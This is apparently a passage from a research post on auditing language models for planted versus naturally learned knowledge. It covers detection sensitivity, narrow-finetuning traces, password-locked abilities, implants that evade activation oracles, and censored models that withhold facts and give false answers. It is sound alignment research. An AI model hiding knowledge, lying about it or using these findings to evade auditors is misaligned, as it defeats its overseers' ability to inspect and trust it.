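Using several methods raises sensitivity only if they miss different implants. If two methods each find 60% of implants, together they find 84% when their misses are independent, but only 60% when they miss the same ones. Methods that read the same layer at the same tokens may well miss the same implants, so researchers should run the whole set of methods on the controls and count the implants that every method misses.

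### Does planted knowledge resemble ordinary knowledge?

All of these figures come from implants, and they apply to an ordinary model only if its knowledge is about as easy to find. There is good reason to doubt that it is, because an ordinary model learns about people from a vast mixture of text in which descriptions of people appear alongside examples of how they behave.

Alex Cloud and Stewy Slocum describe the problem with training on narrow data in *Narrow finetuning is different* (2025). Such training puts no direct constraint on most of a model's behavior, so odd side effects can survive. It can also make the subject of the data too prominent in the model's representations. For example, Slocum's early document-trained models brought up their false facts too readily to be a hard test for auditors. What the model learns may also be fragile. In a comment, a researcher who had worked on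 models with password-protected abilities reports a toy comparison in which the planted behavior was more fragile after fine-tuning than after training from scratch.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* supports the concern about prominence. The traces were nearly absent after ordinary chat training, and they were weaker in models adapted to a whole domain than in models trained on one narrow subject. If this pattern extends to pretraining, tests on implants overestimate the search method's sensitivity, and a model is more likely than calculated to have the knowledge when a search finds nothing. The error could also go the other way, because a concept that a model uses in millions of contexts might have a cleaner representation than a fact it learned from 500 answers.

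One response is to make the implants less artificial. Integrated training and distillation both do this, and their implants were often harder to find. Distillation takes little compute, and the students of preference-trained teachers were especially hard to read. Activation oracles identified the quirk in these students only 5.6% of the time. But integrated training changes only one late stage, and Szablewski and colleagues expect habits acquired earlier to be even harder to detect. Tice and colleagues' work on synthetic documents in pretraining shows that content can be planted from the start, at least in models of moderate size.

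Clymer puts more weight on variety than on realism. To find out whether a vaccine will work on a particular person, researchers look at trials with thousands of different people rather than search for that person's double. Likewise, a search method is more convincing if it finds many kinds of implants, planted in many ways, than if it finds a single realistic one. The analogy is imperfect because the people in a vaccine trial belong to the same population as the patient, whereas a thousand fine-tuned implants might all differ from pretrained knowledge in the same way. Clymer considers the team's own models too simple for the results to transfer to more capable ones.

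How realistic an implant should be also depends on its purpose. A comment on *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case models, which should be at least as hard as the real problem but needn't be realistic, from constructed models, which should resemble the real case. Estimating a search method's sensitivity calls for constructed models. A worst-case implant can still give a cautious low estimate if there is reason to believe that natural knowledge is no harder to find.

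The most direct reply is to test methods on knowledge that nobody planted. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used facts that some models had picked up in ordinary training and later learned to withhold. They found that linear probes trained on unrelated statements could help detect the models' false answers. Researchers could do something similar with knowledge about people by choosing facts that an ordinary model demonstrably uses, such as the different iron needs of men and women, and measuring how often a search finds them when the prompt contains no question about them. The sample would still favor knowledge that shows up readily in behavior, which may also be the easiest to find inside the model.
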